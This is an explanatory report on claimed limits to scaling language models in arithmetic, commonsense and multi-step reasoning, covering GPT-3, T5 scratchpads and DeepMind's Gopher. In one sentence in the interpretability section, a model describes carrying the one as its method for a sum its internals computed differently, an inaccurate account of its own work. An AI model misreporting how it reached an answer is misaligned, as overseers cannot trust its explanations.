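# Arithmetic, commonsense and multi-step reasoning as claimed limits on scaling language models, 2020–2022

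## What counted as a ceiling, and how it was measured

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Between 2020 and early 2022, while a few companies built such models at rapidly growing sizes, researchers and critics made ceiling claims, arguing that making the models larger would not give them certain abilities. Arithmetic, commonsense and multi-step reasoning were prominent examples. In 2022, new ways of prompting and training the models overturned several of these claims within months. How badly a claim failed depends on exactly what it ruled out and on how test scores were used to make the forecast.

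### Tokens, parameters and prompts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe the usual method. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

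The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Each token requires one forward pass, a fixed sequence of computations that takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter. The model therefore does about as much computation per token for a hard sum as for a greeting.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training includes arithmetic and logic only to the extent that they appear in the text. In 2020–2022 the number of parameters was the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion.

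Researchers set language models tasks in two main ways, fine-tuning and standard prompting. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a narrower set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its parameters. Standard prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically placed between 10 and 100 solved examples before a new question and let the model continue the text. For addition, the examples were questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", each with its answer. The examples showed no working, so the model had to give its answer at once.

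Arithmetic tests require the result of a calculation, and in the GPT-3 experiments only the exact number counted. Commonsense tests consist of everyday physical and social questions that most people can answer without study. Multi-step tests consist of problems whose answer depends on several intermediate results. In one example from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The solver has to count one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours, then add them to get seven.

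The score a model can get by guessing differs between these tests. Guessing among four options gets 25% on average, while guessing at a three-digit sum gets almost nothing, so a score of 30% can be poor on the first kind of test and good on the second.

### The scaling laws

The case for building larger models rested on a finding from January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Their yardstick was the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

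L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the loss from about 2.83 to about 2.38, so the geometric mean probability of the right token rises from about 6% to about 9%. These gains were modest but very regular. Similar laws held for data and training compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

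Kaplan and colleagues also advised using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. This is one reason forecasters of the period wrote about parameters and said little about data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022, recommending more data for a given model size. It is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

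The law had to break down at some scale, since no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations for compute and for data contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters, and they conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction. They were estimating where the loss would level off, and did not predict what a model at that level could do.

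### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over every kind of text, and arithmetic makes up very little of that text. A model could steadily improve at spelling, names and grammar, and lower its loss at the predicted rate, without getting any better at addition. It could also learn to add suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues raised this second possibility and compared it to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the growth can't be seen in the smooth total.

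*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, gives examples of abilities that improved abruptly with model size. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. A group of Google models that write computer programs improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size, then went from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled. The paper compares the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on a given day, which is much harder to forecast.

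Task scores are partly predictable. Epoch AI's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance* tested this by forecasting scores for models whose results were already known. Aggregate scores over many tasks were moderately predictable from compute. Scores on single tasks were less predictable, though the forecasts still beat chance and a simple per-task average. Ceiling claims are usually about a single task or a small family of tasks, where this kind of forecasting is weakest.

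Whether reasoning would come with size mattered to people planning for advanced AI. If it did, its arrival depended mostly on money and chips, and they could try to predict the date. But nobody could say when a new idea would come, so if reasoning needed one, people working on safety or regulation could reasonably hope for more time. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists logical reasoning among the possible "walls" that, in 2019, seemed like they might slow or halt AI progress, and counts it among those that have since fallen.

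Some forecasters explicitly linked benchmark scores to dates for advanced AI. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects posts, begun in 2020, that extrapolate the GPT models' benchmark scores to larger models. A reader's comment on a follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, describes two ways to get a date from such work. One assumes that advanced AI arrives when somebody trains a brain-sized model, and the other that it arrives when the trend lines on a set of benchmarks reach superhuman scores. The benchmark method is only as reliable as the trend lines, and a task whose line looked flat pushed the date far into the future.

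### Four strengths of claim

People who said that language models "can't reason" could mean very different things. Four versions are worth keeping apart, and later sections sort each claim by this scale:

- No model trained only on text could do it, in principle. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning.
- No affordable size would do it, in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that models would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on their competition problems, and a similar estimate for school word problems came to 10¹⁶.
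- Scale alone is not enough. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely, after testing their 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical task.
- Present models fail. Brown and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

The boldest claim is that the limit holds in principle, however much data a model is trained on. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which lies outside language. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but it fails when the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon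 out of sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

A single text-only model that did what the argument rules out would refute it, provided both sides agreed on what "text-only" and "did" mean, and both terms are open to dispute. Bender and Koller exempt models that also learn from images or from datasets with labelled answers. They concede that a large collection of program code contains tests pairing inputs with outputs, from which a suitably equipped learner might pick up some meaning. They also allow that a system could score well on an imperfect test without understanding anything. That last concession is a large one for a forecaster who only wants to know what a model will be able to do.

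Claims that reaching a target would take an impractically large model are easier to check because they include a number, but they are also conditional. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that larger budgets would be impractical if the trends they saw continued, and they called for new algorithms. If a much smaller model reaches the target, the forecast was wrong. But that model may have departed from the trend, in which case its success doesn't refute the conditional claim.

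The claim that scale alone is not enough is harder still to overturn. Success with a new training or prompting method does not refute it, because the claim is only about scale by itself. Only the success of a larger model with nothing else changed would refute it, and developers usually change several things at once. Brown and colleagues made a broad version of this claim about their own approach. They expected pure next-token prediction to hit limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images.

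Reports that current models fail can be true without showing how the next model will perform, so quoting them as forecasts is a mistake.

### Drawing the line forward

Estimates like 10³⁵ come from a simple formula. Suppose that accuracy rises by a fixed number of percentage points each time the number of parameters N grows tenfold. Then

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(N)

where b is the gain per tenfold increase and a sets the height of the line. This is log-linear extrapolation. Two models of different sizes are enough to fix a and b, and the size needed for a target score follows by rearranging:

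N = 10^((target − a) / b)

The slope b is the denominator of an exponent, so a small slope gives an enormous N. Suppose a model with a billion parameters (10⁹) scores 4% on an invented test, and the goal is 40%. The N needed to reach that goal then depends entirely on the score of a model a hundred times larger.

| Score at 10⁹ parameters | Score at 10¹¹ parameters | Slope b | Parameters needed for 40% |
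|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 1 | 10⁴⁵ |
| 4% | 8% | 2 | 10²⁷ |
| 4% | 12% | 4 | 10¹⁸ |
| 4% | 28% | 12 | 10¹² |

Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of 2021, had 530 billion parameters (about 5 × 10¹¹), so only the bottom row is close to a size that a company could build. The estimates are also very sensitive to small errors. If the larger model in the second row had scored 9% instead of 8%, the required size would drop from 10²⁷ to about 10²³·⁴, a factor of roughly 4,000. A one-point difference can easily come from the choice of test questions.

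The straight line is also an assumption, and it cannot hold everywhere because it falls below 0% for small models and rises above 100% for very large ones. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* treats an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, is steepest at 50% and flattens near the top, as the more sensible middle guess for most benchmarks. The choice greatly affects extrapolations from low scores. A logistic S-curve through the same invented scores of 4% and 8% reaches 40% at about 10¹⁶·⁵ parameters, more than ten orders of magnitude fewer than the line requires. Two low scores are not enough to determine which shape is right. On GPT-3's three-digit sums, a line through the models below 6 billion parameters would have been almost flat and would not have predicted the largest model's score of 80%.

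Even the right curve describes only models used in the same way as those it was fitted to. If every model answers immediately from a standard prompt, the fitted constants a and b depend on that procedure as much as on the models. The same models may follow a different line, whose slope nobody has yet measured, if they write out their working first or are trained on more mathematics.

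## Adding numbers: from "three plus five" to long sums

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned the phrase into a line of dialogue without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model), by which they meant any system trained only to predict strings of text. This claim is one of the few testable predictions that their argument about meaning produced.

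### Why text was not supposed to be enough

The prediction rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker intends to convey with it. Understanding e means recovering the right i. Training text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that these alone don't give a learner enough to work out what speakers intend. A learner could try to store a plausible reply to everything anyone might say, but people constantly say new things, so the store would have to be infinite.

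Speakers can intend to convey something about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems, as well as about physical objects. Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as another abstract world. They make the same point with the programming language Java. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program outputs, and then asks it to run a program. They admit that the test looks ridiculous and say that this is the point, since what the training data leaves out makes the task impossible.

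Bender and Koller's argument seems weaker for sums than for their octopus, which had never seen a stick. The answer to a sum is text that follows from the question by a fixed rule, and ordinary writing contains plenty of sums alongside their answers. A model could learn the rule as a pattern among symbols, whether or not it connects the word "five" with any five things. Bender and Koller's concession about program tests covers nearly the same case.

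### GPT-3's scores

Before the paper was presented at its conference in July 2020, Brown and colleagues had published results for GPT-3 that contradicted the prediction. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, so it fits the definition of a pure language model. The researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and placed 50 solved examples before each question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers by number of parameters. The last column is for the largest model with no solved examples.

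| Task | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 | 76.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.75 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 34.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Five-digit addition | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 9.3 | 0.65 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 4.25 | 6.1 | 7.05 | 29.2 | 19.8 |
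| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.95 | 21.3 | 9.75 |

A model that gets every two-digit sum right can add three and five, so the prediction failed as worded. GPT-3 also got 77% of two-digit sums right with no solved examples, only a question-and-answer layout. This weakens one possible defence of the prediction, that the solved examples taught GPT-3 something its training text had not. Bender and Koller give that defence some support by allowing that explicitly labelling a piece of text, for example as a summary, may give a model more than pure form.

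Their observation about GPT-2 was accurate. They used a version with 774 million parameters, and a GPT-3 model of almost the same size got 0.7% of two-digit sums right without examples and 3.5% with 50. Their mistake was to generalize to every model of the kind. This doesn't refute their broader thesis, because they never accepted that right answers prove understanding, but for the same reason forecasters can't use it to predict which answers a model will get right.

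The problems in the last row of the table, such as 9 × (7 + 5), use only one-digit numbers, yet GPT-3 did far worse on them than on three-digit addition. It had to find 12 and then multiply it by 9 without writing the 12 down. Multiplication was also hard, and GPT-4 still failed at multiplying longer numbers in 2023.

### Calculation or recall

GPT-3's training text was large enough that it might have contained the answers. Brown and colleagues searched it for their three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than looking up the answer.

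Some early readers of the paper doubted both points. The search would miss a sum that appears in another form, such as a receipt with two prices and a total. A model that had memorised only the one-digit sums, and applied them to each column separately, would also fail to carry, writing 943 instead of 1,053 for 556 + 497.

The scores help to settle the second objection. Two random digits add up to less than ten in 55 cases out of 100, so a model that never carried would get 55% of two-digit sums right, about 30% (0.55²) of three-digit sums, 17% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit sums and 80% on three-digit sums, so it must have carried correctly most of the time on these. It scored 25.5% on four-digit sums, only somewhat better than a model that never carried, and 9.3% on five-digit sums, which is no better. The five-digit score isn't evidence that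 GPT-3 carried, but it doesn't prove that GPT-3 ignored carries in long sums, since it could have made other mistakes.

The three-digit result is the best evidence that the model calculates rather than recalls answers. A large model could memorise all 10,000 possible two-digit questions, but there are a million three-digit ones, and the search of the training data found less than 1% of those sampled.

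Later work also found signs of recall. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites evidence that language models do significantly better on numbers that appear more often in their training text, which should not matter to a model that has fully learned the rule. It also repeats GPT-3's two-digit addition task in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 8, 7 + 1 is written 10, so memorising ordinary sums doesn't help, but someone who understands carrying can adapt. The models solved some of these problems but did substantially worse than in base ten. This is consistent with their having learned a partly general procedure that works best on familiar material, in which case both sides of the original dispute were partly right.

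### How the written form of a number matters

Some of the difficulty came from how models receive numbers. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups characters by how often they occur together, not by place value. *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2".

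In 132 + 232, for example, 132 is split into "1" and "32", and 232 into "23" and "2". To add the units, the model has to add the second digit of "32" to "2". For the tens it needs the first digit of "32" and the second digit of "23", and for the hundreds it needs "1" and the first digit of "23". Other numbers are split in different places. The model is not given the digits inside a token separately, so it has to learn from examples that "32" contains a 3 and a 2, and which columns they belong to in each sum.

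Nogueira and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, on addition with the numbers written in different ways. They used a version with 220 million parameters and trained it on only 1,000 sums.

| Format | How 832 looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 832 | Barely learned two-digit sums; 0% from five digits up |
| Spaced digits | 8 3 2 | Much better on short sums; 0% by 15 digits |
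| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; failed from 20 |
| Digits with place markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Putting spaces between the digits gives each one its own token. The model still has to count how many digits follow a 3 to know whether it means thirty or three hundred, and counting gets harder as numbers get longer. The place markers also remove the need to count, because 10e2 follows the hundreds digit, 10e1 follows the tens digit, and so on.

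So the same model, given the same number of examples, could look incapable of addition or nearly perfect at it, depending on how the numbers were written. A low arithmetic score might therefore reflect the notation rather than a limit on the model's ability. The notation mattered much less when examples were plentiful. After training on 10 million sums of up to 30 digits, the model got only 2.1% of test sums wrong even with ordinary digits.

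### Sums longer than those in training

Nogueira and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a second set of experiments, which tested models on longer numbers than they had trained on. The rule for addition is the same at every length, so a model that has learned it should be able to add these too. When they trained T5 models on numbers of up to 15 digits and tested them on 20-digit numbers, the versions with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero. More data didn't help beyond a certain point. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it had trained on 100,000 examples or 10 million.

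The errors were strange. In one answer, the model wrote the place markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped ten places and continued correctly from 10e27 to the end. This brought the answer closer to the lengths it was trained on.

They wrote that this appeared to be a problem "that neither larger models, more compute, nor more data can solve". They also rejected as "untenable" the view that bigger models and better training would by themselves lead to reasoning. In this report's ranking of claims, theirs is that scale alone is not enough, and it is unusually explicit in naming model size, compute and data.

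Their own results don't fully support the claim about larger models. When the training numbers had up to 50 digits and the test numbers up to 60, accuracy on addition was 0.4% for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, 86% at 220 million, 44% at 770 million and 98.8% at 3 billion. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size, and results varied a lot between training runs, but the largest model did best by about 13 points. They acknowledged that larger models might do better on unfamiliar data. They left out the 11-billion-parameter T5 because of its cost, so their claim covered models much larger than any they had tested. The result on data was firmer, but both results applied to models that gave the answer straight away.

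### Writing out the carries

Giving the answer straight away is awkward for addition because a model writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from the right. In 52 + 148 = 200, the first digit is 2 only because the units carry into the tens and the tens carry into the hundreds, so the model has to work out both carries before it writes anything. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that language models struggled with such tasks at least partly because a single forward pass allows no extra time for a harder sum.

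They changed the task and left the network as it was. They trained the model to write its intermediate working, which they called a scratchpad, before the answer. Their own example is 29 + 57. In the same format, the sum that a model without carrying gets wrong, 556 + 497, looks like this:

| Line the model writes | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| 5 5 6 + 4 9 7 , C: 0 | Copies the problem; the carry C starts at 0 |
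| 5 5 + 4 9 , 3 C: 1 | 6 + 7 = 13: writes 3, carries 1 |
| 5 + 4 , 5 3 C: 1 | 5 + 9 + 1 = 15: writes 5, carries 1 |
| , 0 5 3 C: 1 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10: writes 0, carries 1 |
| 1 0 5 3 | Puts the last carry in front |

Each line requires only one small addition. The text so far contains everything the model needs for the next line (the remaining digits, the finished part of the answer and the carry), so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one forward pass. A longer sum takes more lines. The spaces keep each digit in its own token, as in the spaced format that had helped T5.

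Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits, some with scratchpads and some without. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved sums of the trained lengths. The others failed even at a billion parameters. The models with scratchpads also improved steadily with size on sums of nine and ten digits, which none of the models had trained on, while those without failed completely.

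Scratchpads appear to help because the model writes out the steps, and not only because its training examples show every step. To check this, the researchers took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad.

Nye and colleagues got past the trained length with models smaller than the largest T5 in the earlier study, though going from eight digits to ten is a smaller stretch than going from 15 to 20. The claim about larger models, compute and data still holds in the sense that the fix came from a new format, not from scale. But once the format had changed, larger models did do better on longer numbers. Anyone who had read the claim as a forecast about larger models would not have expected this.

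Writing out intermediate steps also helped with tasks other than addition. A 137-billion-parameter model given four examples evaluated 8.8% of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term. Nye and colleagues also tried a test very close to Bender and Koller's Java test, and cited their criticism. They asked the same model to predict the output of short programs in Python, another programming language. With three examples and no further training, it got 11% right directly and 26.5% with a line-by-line record of the variables, under slightly more lenient scoring. These scores are low, but the thought experiment suggested that a model trained on web documents and dialogue, as this one was, should not be able to do this at all. Bender and Koller could answer that web pages sometimes show code next to its output, which would count as more than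 pure form.

Scratchpad working had to fit into 512 tokens, and for each new task somebody had to design the steps and produce training examples. Chain-of-thought prompting soon removed much of that work by getting models to write their steps from a few examples in the prompt. But writing out the steps didn't guarantee correct answers for sums of every length. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports tests on sums of up to 30 digits, with smaller models fine-tuned on 1,000 sums of one to five digits and GPT-3 prompted with four examples. Detailed steps and markers for digit positions seemed to make the rule easier to learn, but no technique solved addition completely.

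### What happens inside a model that adds

Since 2024, researchers have looked inside language models to see how they produce a sum when they answer directly. They have generally found that models do calculate, but not in the way taught at school.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studies three-digit addition with probes, small models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes worked well when they treated digits as points on a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. A circle with ten positions suits addition because adding two digits' angles gives the last digit of their sum. If each digit d sits at an angle of 36° × d, then 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. This is the position of 2, the correct last digit of 12. The full turn, which stands for the carry, is lost,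 so the model needs another way to track it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a fuller version of this, in which models represent a number on a helix. The helix combines circles, which are good for exact digits, with a straight line that tracks overall size. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar split in 2025 when they traced the sum 36 + 59 through their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual method of carrying the one, which is presumably the most common explanation in its training text.

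Models also seem to overcome some of the problems that tokenization causes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examines models whose vocabularies contain whole numbers such as 147 as single tokens. These models still use separate pathways to handle the digits in different positions. Since the tokenizer hadn't separated the digits, the models must have learned to do so in ordinary training. The small T5 model could not learn this skill from 1,000 examples.

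None of this amounts to a single rule that works at every length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on adding pairs of numbers with up to nine digits. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that was good at it to have learned a general procedure. They found instead that Gemma's method changed with the number of digits. For a small model answering directly, the length problem that Nogueira and colleagues identified remained.

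Short sums are no longer a challenge. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, got 100% on the simple additions and subtractions in *Modular Arithmetic*, and three other models scored at least 98.5%. These were base models, not fine-tuned on arithmetic or on following instructions. They had trained on far more text than GPT-3, so the number of parameters turned out to be a poor guide to when models would gain this ability.

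A model with a calculator or a programming tool can get an exact answer to a long sum, but without one it has to write out the columns and get every one right. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a scratchpad grows with the calculation, can become hard to use reliably over long sequences, and has no built-in check on whether one step follows from the last. If a model gets each column right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a 50-digit sum right only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per column, that rises to about 95%.

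## Gopher: what 280 billion parameters did not improve

In December 2021, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind published a much broader comparison than the work on addition, which had tested one narrow skill. They trained six language models, the largest of which was Gopher, and ran them on 152 tasks. Size helped with most of the tasks but did little for several kinds of mathematics and logic. These results are some of the best evidence from the period for the claim that scale alone is not enough.

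### Six models, one training text

The Gopher models had 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Each trained on 300 billion tokens from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of English web pages, books, news articles and code. Companies train their models on different text, so comparisons between them confuse the effect of size with that of training data. The Gopher models differed mainly in their number of parameters and in training compute, since a larger model needs more computation for every token. Rae and colleagues use "scale" to mean both together. They held the amount of data fixed, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

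Of the 152 tasks, 57 came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in academic and professional subjects. Another 62 came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests that many researchers wrote for language models. Twenty measured how well the models predicted various kinds of text, and the remaining 13 covered reading, fact-checking, general knowledge and common sense.

For each task, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the five smaller models. Gopher did no better on 16 tasks, improved the score by up to 25% on 57, and by more than 25% on 79. The table gives accuracy in percent for some tasks at both ends of this range.

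| Task | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 27.4 | 83.3 |
| Medical Genetics | 24.0 | 69.0 |
| High-school reading comprehension | 30.6 | 71.6 |
| Figure of Speech Detection | 12.7 | 52.7 |
| Elementary Mathematics | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| Logic Grid Puzzle | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| High School Mathematics | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Abstract Algebra | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Temporal Sequences | 25.4 | 19.0 |

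Rae and colleagues concluded that for "certain flavours" of mathematical or logical reasoning "it is unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". In an appendix they added that larger models were unlikely to "spontaneously understand" abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. In another they were more cautious, writing that it is generally hard to draw conclusions about the limits of better language models because changes in training and data can bring new abilities.

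### Falling from chance to chance

Gopher did worse than a smaller model on Abstract Algebra, High School Mathematics and Temporal Sequences, a task about working out when somebody could have done something. The two mathematics results are weak evidence that size harmed the models' reasoning. Both exams are part of MMLU, where questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and the models' scores are close to that. The Abstract Algebra scores are all whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 questions. If so, Gopher got three fewer questions right than the 7.1-billion-parameter model, a difference that guessing alone would often produce.

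On High School Mathematics, a model with 417 million parameters beat Gopher, scoring 27.0%. On Temporal Sequences, the best score in the family, 30.2%, came from the 44-million-parameter model, which is less than a six-thousandth of Gopher's size. It seems unlikely that such a small model was better than Gopher at following a timetable.

One of the largest falls was on GRE Reading Comprehension, a BIG-bench task, where the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% and Gopher scored 27.3%. But Gopher did far better than the smaller model on the school reading tests, which have many more questions. Every score in the Gopher family on the GRE task is a multiple of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions, and Gopher got five fewer right.

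So the drops in score are weak evidence that greater size hurts performance. The flat scores are better evidence that it did not help, since Gopher still scored at or near chance on the two mathematics exams despite having thousands of times more parameters than the smallest model.

### Answers without working

Outside the text-prediction tasks, the models rarely wrote answers. Rae and colleagues gave the model a question with its options, measured the probability it assigned to each, and counted the most probable one as its choice. For the MMLU exams, they compared the probabilities of "(A)", "(B)" and so on as the next piece of text. The model therefore could not write out intermediate results when a question required them.

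The researchers tested the model without having it write answers because the quality of a written answer also depends on how they pick tokens from the model's probabilities, and they wanted to measure the model by itself. This is sensible for comparing models, but it gives only weak evidence of what a model could do with working. Nye and colleagues' scratchpads had shown that models could add much better when they wrote out the steps.

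Rae and colleagues found that size seemed to make little difference to performance on the tasks that BIG-bench labels as multi-step. On one of these, StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the score rose from 56.8% at 7.1 billion parameters to 61.0% at 280 billion. One would expect writing out the reasoning steps to help most on tasks like this. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which cites the Gopher study for the problem it addresses, reports that such steps let large models do tasks with "otherwise … flat scaling curves".

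Although TruthfulQA is not a reasoning test, the Gopher study's results on it show that a larger model can appear to bring almost no improvement because of how researchers ask the questions. The test uses questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and guessing gets 22.6%. When Rae and colleagues gave no solved examples and didn't list the options, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 25.3% and Gopher scored 27.3%, a gain of 2 points. With ten solved examples and the options listed, the scores were 22.9% and 43.7%, a gain of 21 points.

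### The missing sizes

Gopher is about 39 times larger than the next-largest model in its family. Performance can change a lot over such a range, as GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition had shown.

The same thing happened with the Gopher family's average MMLU score, which was 25.7% at 417 million parameters, 27.3% at 1.4 billion and 29.5% at 7.1 billion. A log-linear extrapolation from the first and last scores predicts about 34% for a 280-billion-parameter model, but Gopher scored 60.0%. Someone who had seen only the three smaller models' results could reasonably have argued that size hardly helps with exams in law, medicine or history.

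This makes it risky to forecast that a task still flat at 280 billion parameters will stay flat. Results from the six models don't show whether Abstract Algebra would improve as law did, but at a larger size, or whether it needed something other than scale. Rae and colleagues' "unlikely" is their judgement on that question, not something the results establish.

### Small gains from high scores

The counts of 16, 57 and 79 tasks are based on relative gain, which is Gopher's improvement over the best smaller model divided by that model's score. If the smaller model scores 80%, even a perfect score for Gopher is a relative gain of 25%.

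Two BIG-bench tasks show how this can mislead. On Entailed Polarity, where the model judges what a sentence implies, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 89.5%. Gopher made less than half as many errors, but the relative gain is only 20%, so the task counts as a small improvement. On Implicit Relations, where the model infers how people in a text are related, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 36.4%. This rise is smaller in points and leaves most answers wrong, but it counts as a large improvement because the relative gain is 33%.

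Rae and colleagues attributed the modest gains in common sense largely to the smaller models already doing fairly well. Accuracy rose with model size on all four of the separate commonsense benchmarks.

Rae and colleagues had a better reason to doubt the benefits of scale when they compared Gopher with other companies' models. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 78.9%, Gopher 79.2% and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion 80.2%. The best model fine-tuned for the test scored 93.9%. They suggested that still larger models might not do much better, but said this needed more investigation. All three models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how a larger model would perform with more data.

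Gopher was worse at predicting a collection of mathematics problems than Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, and Rae and colleagues suspected that their tokenizer represented numbers poorly. This may have held back all the Gopher models at mathematics, but it can't explain why the largest failed to beat the smaller ones, which used the same tokenizer.

### How the finding lost its qualifications

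The paper reports a "reduced benefit" from scale in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and limits its forecast to certain kinds of mathematical and logical task. DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), was less careful. It said that scale "does not significantly improve results" in areas such as logical reasoning and common-sense tasks, and omitted both the qualification about certain kinds of task and the explanation that small models already had high commonsense scores.

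Other summaries made stronger claims. In the Alignment Newsletter (2022), a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah wrote that scale had "not much effect or even a negative effect" in all three categories. This is fair for the two mathematics exams, but too strong for common sense and for logic tasks such as Entailed Polarity. The technology news site InfoQ listed logical and mathematical reasoning among the tasks where larger models were no more accurate, but later in the article quoted the milder phrase "reduced benefit".

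Some coverage distinguished Gopher's present performance from future limits. In the Fortune article *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, Kahn (2021) reported that Gopher fell well short of people in common sense and mathematics. This was true and was not a forecast. He also quoted DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals, who said that they did not think "language or scale is the only way to go", a view compatible with expecting scale to help a lot.

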